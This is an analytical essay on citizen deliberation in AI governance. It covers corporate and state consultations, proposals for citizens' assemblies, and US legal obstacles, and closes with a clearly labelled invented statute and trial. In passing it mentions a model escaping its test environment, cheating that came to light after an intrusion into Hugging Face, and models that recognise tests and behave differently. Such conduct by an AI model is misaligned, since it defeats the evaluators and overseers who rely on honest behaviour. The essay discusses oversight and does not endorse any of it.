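In May 2026 Governor Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's programme for online public discussion, to every resident. A pilot after the Los Angeles fires had produced 19 recommendations on recovery. The first statewide topic was AI's effect on work. Residents could answer a questionnaire between 7 May and 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The California Office of Data and Innovation said in *California wants to hear from you* that a lottery would then pick interested respondents for small online discussion groups.

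More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Because they had all volunteered, the lottery could not make the groups representative of the state's roughly 39 million residents. The governor announced the final report on 13 October. The most popular themes were holding companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One participant suggested testing models for bias before release.

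The state promised only that the recommendations would "help guide" its policy. In May, the California Governor's Office (2026) said they would also inform work under an executive order on AI that Newsom issued. But the report appeared a month after he signed the state's new law on children's use of chatbots. He leaves office in January 2027, so any effect will depend largely on his successor.

There is little evidence so far from Washington, D.C., that public deliberation on AI has changed decisions. Anthis and colleagues mention the city's use of Deliberation.io but don't report any decision that the platform changed. The technology office that adopted it is also part of the city's executive.

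A recent South Korean assembly discussed climate policy, though it is sometimes grouped with these exercises. Fifty randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district took part, while AI tools sorted and summarised comments from other citizens, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. Euiyoung Kim, the political scientist who ran the assembly, sits on the presidential council on AI strategy. The council may learn from it about using AI in public discussion, but the assembly gave no advice about governing AI.

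Switzerland has a closer example of an assembly on AI outside the executive's control. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a public university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents their 20 proposals alongside a survey of 734 people. Universities can convene an assembly without a minister's approval, but nobody in government then has to respond to its proposals.

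### Facebook's votes

In 2009, Facebook made a stronger promise to its users than any AI company has made to the public. After protests over a change to its terms of service, it let users vote on its governing documents. A proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part.

| Vote | Question | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
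|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New or old terms of service | About 665,000 | 74% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | New or existing privacy policy | About 342,000 | 87% for the existing policy | Adopted the new policy |
| December 2012 | Whether to end the votes | About 669,000 | 88% against ending them | Ended them |

Turnout in Facebook's votes never reached 1%. By December 2012 Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed roughly 300 million votes, more than twice as many as Americans had cast in that year's presidential election. Most users had little reason to read a legal document and vote on it, and Facebook decided how prominently to advertise each vote. Facebook technically kept its promise, since no binding result ever went against it, but it used the low turnout to abolish the voting system against the wishes of nearly everyone who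 voted.

### Meta's board and forums

Meta, formerly Facebook, later turned to experts and deliberative polls. It finances the Oversight Board through a trust and helped choose the first members, who included lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister. The board has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

The Oversight Board has, however, influenced Meta's rules on AI-generated content. In February 2024 it reviewed a video edited to falsely show President Biden touching his granddaughter inappropriately. The board agreed that Meta could leave the video up, because the company's rule covered only videos altered by AI to show people saying things they had not said. But it called the rule incoherent and recommended labels for a much wider range of manipulated material. In April Meta announced broader labels, crediting the board's advice and its own survey of more than 23,000 people.

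The timing and Meta's explanation make this good evidence of influence over a document. It is weaker evidence of public control, because the board's members are appointed experts. Meta can also still bypass the board on larger questions. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

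Meta ran its Community Forums for ordinary users with Stanford. In the first, in 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. They covered questions such as what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data. In 2023, participants broadly accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

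Meta said that the forums would inform its work but did not commit in advance to following them. Participants' views on disclosure also matched what the company already had reasons to do, so any influence is hard to identify. Landemore considers the forums proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, but wants Meta to replace its occasional pilots with a permanent institution.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

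In May 2023 OpenAI announced grants of $100,000 each for ten teams to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team had samples of Americans write rules for how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Konya, Schirch and colleagues reported in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) that each set of rules had the support of at least 75% of the public overall and at least 70% of every major demographic group.

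The ten projects produced methods and software, but OpenAI had not promised to adopt any rules they generated. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a team to continue the work. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, says the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

OpenAI used public input more directly in August 2025. It asked just over 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI revised some passages and gave reasons for leaving others alone. For example, it refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale manipulation.

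The exercise changed the Spec, but its effect on ChatGPT is less clear. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so the new wording may have altered some answers, but the company did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the public's changes. OpenAI's explanations came close to a reasoned reply, although no law required one and the company chose which disagreements to discuss. The participants worked separately, so the exercise was a survey rather than a deliberation.

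### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic did make such a comparison. The company trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a text describing the values and behaviour it wants. In the Collective Constitutional AI project of 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative. The experiment went through four stages:

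1. Participants used Polis, the program behind Taiwan's consultation on Uber, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then kept those with broad support across the two main groups of opinion.
3. They reworded the statements as instructions suitable for training. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities.
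4. They trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and gave both the same tests.

The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other model on a test covering nine social characteristics, including age, disability and race. The effect was modest, and the researchers' decisions about which statements to keep and how to word them may have contributed to it.

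Anthropic did not release the public's model as a product. But when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the training of the new model, which millions of people could use. The exercise did not determine whether or when Anthropic released Claude 3.

Anthropic did not repeat the process for the new constitution it published in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and some outside experts, according to Landemore, who urges the company to open the next revision to the public. The new text explains Anthropic's reasoning at length, and an explanation like that is harder to assemble from short statements that people vote on. This is a practical reason to have only a few authors, but a representative group could still review their draft.

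In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. The interviews reached about 80 times as many people as the 2023 experiment but gave each of them less influence. Participants did not discuss their answers with one another or vote on any rules. The interviews included only Claude users, so people who avoid AI, or whose jobs it threatens, were probably underrepresented.

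The AI interviewer could also affect the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that some participants at a workshop in Seoul warned that in an interview project of this size, the AI decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report what people said. Landemore raises a related problem, citing *The Economist*'s comparison of 25 models with surveys of public values in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and reduced the variety of moral views.

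### Why no exercise has decided a release

| Exercise | Effect on a document | Effect on a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Possible, on advertising rules in the anti-fraud law | None reported |
| Belgium's panel, 2024 | None on the AI Act, which was already settled | None reported |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Meta's forums on AI, 2023 and 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
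| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Clear: changes to the Model Spec | Likely, but not measured separately |
| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | Clear: one principle in Claude 3's constitution | Measured in a research model |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | None reported | None reported |

The simplest reason these deliberations have not affected any releases is that nobody asked participants whether a company should release a particular model. They discussed how chatbots should answer, how platforms should label content and what AI should do for society.

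OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also did not need to wait for the results of their consultations, and they continued to develop and release models in the meantime. In Cambridge and South Korea, by contrast, work had stopped while the panels met. None of the three companies had named a result that would make it delay a release.

These exercises may have influenced companies without outsiders knowing, because companies publish little about their discussions before a release. For example, a manager who had read a forum's results might have argued for a delay. Even so, the users' complaints about GPT-4o are better evidence of public influence over deployment than any of these exercises.

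### Consultation or publicity?

The companies give respectable reasons for asking the public. When OpenAI announced its grants, it said that no single company should decide how powerful AI behaves. Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for the Oversight Board, writing in 2018 that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech by itself. Public input may also improve the product, as Anthropic's test for bias suggests, and can reveal how people in different countries expect a model to behave.

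Companies also have self-interested reasons to consult the public. A consultation can make them look responsible while legislators are considering stricter rules, and it costs little compared with delaying a model. Claudia Chwalisz's criticism that the laboratories keep control of the agenda applies to every corporate exercise described here.

Outsiders can check a company's commitments but not its motives. Before a consultation, a company could say which decision was open, what level of support would change it and when it would reply. Facebook did much of this in 2009, but set a threshold that users had almost no chance of reaching. OpenAI made no such promise in 2025, but afterwards explained why it had rejected some proposals. Neither approach would let the public stop a company determined to go ahead.

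Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped design Engaged California, has become Anthropic's head of global affairs, as Gardels notes in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. Cuéllar has said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances. His appointment brings experience of public deliberation into the company but gives the public no additional authority there.

### The Citizens' Track on AI

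Campaigners are also trying to bring ordinary people into international talks. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states. The UN describes it as a place where governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and technical experts exchange practices and develop common approaches, but it cannot order a company to withhold a model.

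The campaign for a citizens' track grew out of discussions at a symposium held alongside India's AI summit in early 2026, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Connected by Data, a campaign group that works on public involvement in decisions about data, is the campaign's interim secretariat. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), Davies, Field Reid and colleagues set out the campaign's plan for local assemblies on AI to feed into a global deliberation, whose conclusions governments would consider in the UN talks.

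The proposal's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran Belgium's panel. Such consultancies have relevant experience, but they also earn money from organising assemblies. Petit and Oleart argue that their lobbying has helped spread citizens' panels across Europe. Their financial interest is a reason to have someone independent evaluate the results, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

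The campaign has gained some access to the UN process. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes the written submission it sent after the Dialogue's co-chairs invited contributions. The campaign launched publicly on 7 July 2026 at a roundtable in Geneva, according to Connected by Data (2026). The Global Network Initiative reports that the co-chairs also spoke at a session of a larger gathering that the campaign helped to coordinate.

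The Citizens' Track on AI does not yet seem to have obtained a formal role for citizens. On 31 July it was still recommending ways to support one at the next Dialogue. The UN's announcement of the 2027 meeting does not list randomly chosen citizens among the participants. In September the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, which local groups can use without the UN's permission.

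## Could a citizens' assembly decide on frontier AI deployment?

A citizens' assembly could plausibly decide how much risk from frontier AI the public will accept, and later judge whether companies and officials respected that decision. It would do badly at investigating an incident or stopping a dangerous model within hours. Most proposals for AI assemblies would give members no power over releases.

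### The main proposals

Hélène Landemore has co-written several of these proposals. An early version, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), linked a global assembly on AI to local ones.

By September 2026, Landemore and Tang wanted a global assembly to act as a witness that rival companies and governments would all believe. On 12 September, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman had made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals have little reason to trust evaluators who are hired by a laboratory and apply its own risk thresholds. An independent assembly drawn from the whole world might be more credible, but in this role it could not order anyone to slow down.

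The assembly's members could not inspect a model themselves, so their conclusions would depend on how much access the evaluators had. They would also need to be free to speak. A Chinese member who reported that a Chinese laboratory was cheating would face risks at home, and American officials might discount that member's vote because of those risks.

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a consultation with three tiers, which would start quickly and become more thorough if time allowed:

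1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft, with separate results for each region.
2. People would discuss and improve the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. The United Nations would convene it, and it could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

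The result would be a "global constitution" for AI that, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, governments and campaigners could cite but no court could enforce. Landemore suggests that those who ignored it might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. But American companies and the US government control most of the advanced chips, and they are among the parties the text would need to restrain. The companies would also own the chatbots that asked the questions and summarised the answers. Landemore accepts that this would limit the draft's legitimacy, and relies on the slower tiers to correct it.

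In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models. Laboratories and research organisations could submit candidates, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions.

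Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, or train one model for the government and another for everyone else. Frazier expects few to refuse, and thinks private customers would come to prefer the approved models too. But a constitution governs how a model behaves, so the council would have no say over whether a company trained or released it. The executive would also have a large role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would help prepare the briefing and assess the candidates. It could also convene the council to amend a constitution that new AI capabilities had made inadequate. The council might also choose a constitution with limits that the armed forces refuse to accept, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

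Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that an assembly of citizens from all over the world should replace OpenAI's appointed directors or join them. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly* describes their idea, which was a response to the company's structure. A board with a duty to humanity was supposed to control the for-profit business. Joining the board would bring citizens close to decisions about training and internal use, which most outside bodies never see. But a board can have less control in practice than it has on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

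Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options:

- citizens review AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly considers AI
- organisers hold a series of dialogues around the world
- people contribute through a "collective intelligence" process that relies on technology
- existing deliberative bodies take up AI as a topic

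All five feed public views into decisions that others make. In a January 2025 paper for DemocracyNext, Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz doubt that a global assembly is the right place to start and argue for local and regional engagement instead. A city council can act on advice about its own use of AI, but it has no more power over a frontier model than a town that votes on a data centre does.

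### Setting acceptable risk

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks: setting acceptable risk, diagnosing an incident, responding to an emergency, and reviewing conduct afterwards. Xiyue considers assemblies "exceptionally well suited" to setting acceptable risk, because it is a question about a society's values and does not need an immediate answer. The evidence on lay members' competence also supports this view.

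An assembly that meets over several weekends cannot keep up with individual releases, but it can set a limit on what any model may do, including models that do not exist yet. Most of the evidence could be public, because members need to know how likely and how harmful an attack would be, but not how to carry it out. Secret intelligence about terrorists or foreign hackers is harder to handle. A lawyer with security clearance could check that the public summary was fair, though members would have to trust the lawyer. Companies would know most about what a delay would cost them but would have reason to exaggerate, so members would also need other estimates.

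A strict limit could cost a company billions of dollars, which makes lobbying likely. A law could keep members' names secret until they vote and treat private approaches as a crime, like jury tampering. Companies could still advertise to the whole population while the assembly was meeting, and they could afford to. In 2025, AI investors and executives launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Short terms give lobbyists less time to reach members, but Frazier's councillors would serve for two years, and industry experts would help write their training materials.

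A legal limit would also remove companies' fear of slowing down alone. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) compares their voluntary pledges with early efforts to protect the ozone layer. Investors made managers switch refrigerants only after an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, set a date. Austin (2026) notes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that AI companies also say antitrust law discourages them from coordinating on safety. A legal limit on all of them would require no agreement between competitors. But it would apply only within one country, and courts could enforce it only if someone could measure whether a model had exceeded it.

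### Diagnosing an incident

When a model escapes its test environment, somebody has to find out what it did and whether it could happen again. Xiyue thinks assemblies are unsuited to this investigation because it requires speed and specialist knowledge, and because sharing the details with a large group could spread dangerous information.

Even specialists need access to a company's internal systems. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's monitoring, which outsiders can carry out only with the company's permission. Without outside scrutiny, a problem may stay hidden until it does damage. Tang recounts that after the intrusion into Hugging Face, an incident report acknowledged earlier cheating, but that this time the cheating came to light only after an outside company was harmed.

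An assembly could not do this work itself, but it could recommend that the law require such access. This requirement would matter most if a company refused to give it.

According to Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate tests before release and incident reporting. They have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' system works only because a government commission supervises it, while the AI authority will have no such supervisor. A citizens' assembly that met for a few weekends a year could not provide that supervision.

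In an incident investigation, companies would have little reason to lobby assembly members, but an investigator might favour a company in the hope of a job or the next contract. The evidence might be spread across several companies' servers in different countries, so investigators would need legal power to demand records, penalties for anyone who withheld them, and help from foreign governments. Citizens could still have the power to order an investigation, so that neither the company nor a minister could decide that an incident was too minor to examine.

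### Responding to an emergency

Officials can act within hours, which is the best argument for leaving emergencies to them. Xiyue would have an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance. Members might decide what kind of event justifies a suspension, who may order it and how long it may last.

These limits would help control both the executive and the companies. If a suspension lapses after 14 days unless a court renews it, officials cannot quietly turn an emergency into a permanent ban. The rules could also require officials to show a judge any information they acted on but could not publish. Assembly members would hear little secret information because they would be discussing procedures, not a live attack. Companies would do most of their lobbying during those discussions, asking for narrow definitions and exemptions.

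A company is often the first to know that its model has done something dangerous, and may for a while be the only one, so a power to suspend models is useless unless companies must report such incidents immediately. Shutting a model down also depends on engineers at the company or at the data centres it rents, some of which may be abroad, and nobody can switch off copies that others have downloaded. If an assembly listed the emergencies in which officials may act, it could fail to foresee the one that happens. Officials would then have to break the rules or wait, so it would be safer to set rules about who may act and for how long.

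### Reviewing conduct afterwards

Xiyue considers a citizens' assembly well suited to reviewing past conduct, since members would compare what officials and companies did with what the public had asked of them. Members would have time to demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so they would depend less on what a company chose to disclose. Organisers could also choose the panel by lottery after the event, leaving lobbyists little time to reach its members.

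California's civil grand juries already do something similar in local government. Each county has one, usually with 19 residents who serve for a year. Judges screen the candidates, and a lottery typically decides who sits. The jurors take an oath of secrecy, can obtain public records and subpoenas, and publish their findings. Elected county officials must answer within 60 days and governing bodies within 90, and they must say whether they will carry out each recommendation. The juries have no power over private companies, so a version for AI would need a new law.

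A small panel under oath, like a jury, can hear dangerous information in private and publish a version without the technical details. It might still lack the jurisdiction to obtain decisive records or testimony from abroad. People who know that a model caused harm also tend to think the danger was obvious all along, which could distort the verdict, so the panel should see what decision-makers knew at the time before it learns what happened next. A critical report would have more effect if it led to a new safety test, a hearing on the company's licence, or some other definite action.

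### Federal law in the United States

Congress could easily create an advisory assembly, but the Constitution makes it hard to create one with binding power. The Appointments Clause does not include a lottery among the ways to choose federal "officers". The president appoints the most senior ones with the Senate's consent. For "inferior" officers, Congress may give the choice to the president alone, a court or the head of a department.

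The Supreme Court counts people as officers if they have significant authority under federal law and hold a continuing position. Citizens who set a binding industry-wide limit would surely have significant authority. A court might well also see the assembly as a continuing office with changing occupants, because it would meet every year and make a general rule. Supporters could argue that the members would serve only temporarily, like jurors, who are not officers, but a jury decides only one case.

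Congress could ask a court or a cabinet secretary to appoint the people chosen by lottery. This would make the members inferior officers at most. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that inferior officers in the patent office could not make decisions that no superior could review. Someone answerable to the president would therefore need the power to overrule the assembly.

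Treating the members as private citizens would create a different problem, because courts are stricter when Congress delegates power to private parties. Congress may let others fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts rarely find that it has given too little guidance. But in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy, but emphasised that a government agency kept control.

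The safest federal statute would require a regulator either to adopt the assembly's limit or to publish its reasons for refusing, and would let people challenge weak reasons in court. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the regulator's leaders, so the statute would create only a strong duty to respond. Congress could also commit itself to voting on the limit. Between 1988 and 2005, it closed military bases using lists that commissions drew up and politicians had to accept or reject as a whole. A similar procedure would stop legislators from weakening the assembly's limit clause by clause, but the president and Congress could still reject it.

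Congress might take a bolder route by writing several complete risk limits and letting an assembly choose which one takes effect. A possible precedent is *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory tobacco inspection to begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favour. Congress had written the rule, and the growers decided only whether it would apply to them. Nobody has tested whether the precedent would cover people chosen by lottery to decide for everyone else.

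Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a more conventional first step, in which Congress would set up a bipartisan commission with public and private members, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baird would also immediately require companies to accept embedded independent reviewers. An advisory commission would avoid the constitutional problems and could draft the law that an assembly needs, though it would be another appointed body.

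### States, referendums and company charters

States have more freedom to give a citizens' assembly binding power, because the Appointments Clause does not apply to state officials. Michigan's voters gave 13 citizens binding power over electoral maps by amending the state constitution, and voters in a state such as California could give citizens similar power over AI risk limits. Congress could override those limits. Companies might also argue that one state was regulating the whole national market, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. A state could probably apply a similar condition to models that companies offer to its residents.

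A state could also let an assembly trigger a referendum. If the legislature rejected the assembly's proposed limit, the proposal would go on the next ballot, much as British Columbia held a referendum on the voting system its assembly had proposed. Voters would then make the binding decision, though the vote might be up to two years away. The United States has no national referendum, so only states and cities could do this.

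Company charters avoid these problems because shareholders can agree to limits that a government could not easily impose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where only a human can be a director. An assembly therefore could not take a board seat, but a charter could let it elect directors or require its consent before a release. Anthropic created a comparable body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and gradually gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. An assembly with the same status would have power only as long as investors tolerated it, and it would have no influence over the company's competitors.

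Other constitutions are more flexible. The British Parliament could give an assembly binding power in an ordinary Act, though a later Parliament could remove it just as easily. In the European Union, the 1958 *Meroni* judgment restricts how much discretion EU institutions can hand to outside bodies. Deciding how much risk to accept involves much discretion, so the Commission or the EU's legislators would have to adopt the assembly's limit as their own.

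### Does everyone else have to defer blindly?

Even a lawful assembly might not deserve the power to decide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving the final decision to a mini-public, such as a citizens' assembly, requires all other citizens to defer to it blindly.

Suppose 60% of the public want a company to release a model, and an assembly's members start out split the same way. After six weekends of evidence, 60% of the members vote against release. The assembly no longer reflects what the public thinks. Its supporters say it reflects what the public would think if everyone had heard the evidence. Lafont replies that people outside cannot know whether they would have changed their minds too or sided with the minority. They also cannot vote the members out. They have less reason to see the decision as their own the more the discussion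 changes members' opinions.

Lafont supports assemblies that inform public debate or challenge politicians, but she objects to using them to bypass the slower work of persuading the rest of the public.

Landemore defends assemblies with real power in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that a majority of citizens can authorise such an assembly in advance, for example in a referendum, which gives it a democratic mandate without electing its members. An assembly can also publish its evidence and reasons, accept proposals from outside and send its conclusions to a public vote. Citizens who can follow and contest its work are not deferring to it blindly, and they already accept laws from elected legislators whose debates few of them follow.

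Voters can remove legislators, though, so the comparison is limited. The argument about authorisation is stronger. Michigan's voters knew they were giving up control over maps, and they could amend the constitution again to take it back. No public has yet made that choice about AI. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but those people did not thereby agree to let a lottery decide who writes the standards.

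Secrecy makes Lafont's objection harder to answer. If members stop a release because of evidence that nobody else is allowed to see, the public has to trust them in the way she describes. An annual limit that members debate in public is much easier to defend than a closed vote on one model.

### An illustrative statute

The following law, model and test results are invented. A large American state amends its constitution so that citizens can set limits on AI risk, and then passes a statute with four parts:

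1. Each year a lottery selects 150 residents, who meet over six weekends and set a limit for each danger that the statute lists.
2. A state office assigns an independent evaluator to each new frontier model. A levy on all developers pays for the work, so no company can choose or directly pay its own evaluator.
3. A company may not offer the model to the state's residents until the evaluator certifies that it is within the limits.
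4. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an unlawful release, and a company can challenge an evaluator's refusal.

In 2028 the assembly considers whether AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. The evaluators' test uses a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. One group of novices attempts it with ordinary internet access, and another attempts it with both internet access and the AI model. The citizens decide that the model should be allowed to raise the success rate by at most five percentage points.

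| Date | What happens | Where the scheme is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2028 | The assembly sets the five-point limit | It does not say how certain the evaluator must be |
| 5 June | A company finishes training its model, and its staff start using it | The statute does not cover internal use |
| 19 June | The evaluator gets access | It depends on the company to supply the version it will really sell |
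| 3 July to 25 August | 400 novices take part in the trial | The trial covers one danger on the list and none outside it |
| 8 September | The evaluator refuses to certify the model because the result is too uncertain | The statute does not define "within the limits" |
| 11 September | The company releases the model in other states and abroad | Residents can reach it by disguising their location |
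| 15 September | The company sues | A judge now has to settle the question the assembly left open |
| 20 October | The court orders the evaluator to issue the certificate | The state has lost its only means of delaying the release |
| 23 October | The company releases the model in the state | Updates do not require a new test |
| 14 November | Outside researchers find an easy way around its safeguards | The certificate remains valid |

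The lawsuit is about a small difference in the trial's results. Of the 200 novices with only the internet, 20 (10%) succeeded. Of the 200 who also had the model, 26 (13%) succeeded. The company says it passed because this three-point increase is below the five-point limit. But chance could easily shift a result from groups this small. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.13 × 0.87/200), or about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to +9 points. The attorney general says the company has not shown that the model is safe, because the true increase could be as high as nine points.

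Both sides have the statistics right, but they disagree about who should bear the risk of uncertainty. The assembly was supposed to make that kind of value judgement. Its members left the question open, so a judge decides it instead. A rule that the whole interval must fall below five points would have settled the case but made testing much slower. At the same success rates, the evaluator would need about 1,950 people in each group, nearly ten times as many.

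The company used the model internally for the 20 weeks between finishing it and releasing it in the state. Better drafting could remove some of these weaknesses. The statute could cover internal use at companies based in the state, require new tests after major updates and let officials suspend a certificate for a few weeks when researchers find a serious flaw. The assembly could decide each year how much uncertainty to accept.

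Other weaknesses would remain. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so even an honest evaluator with full access may get the wrong answer. Congress could override the whole statute while the trial was running. A state generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, so the Pentagon could have started using the model in June regardless of what the 150 citizens had decided.
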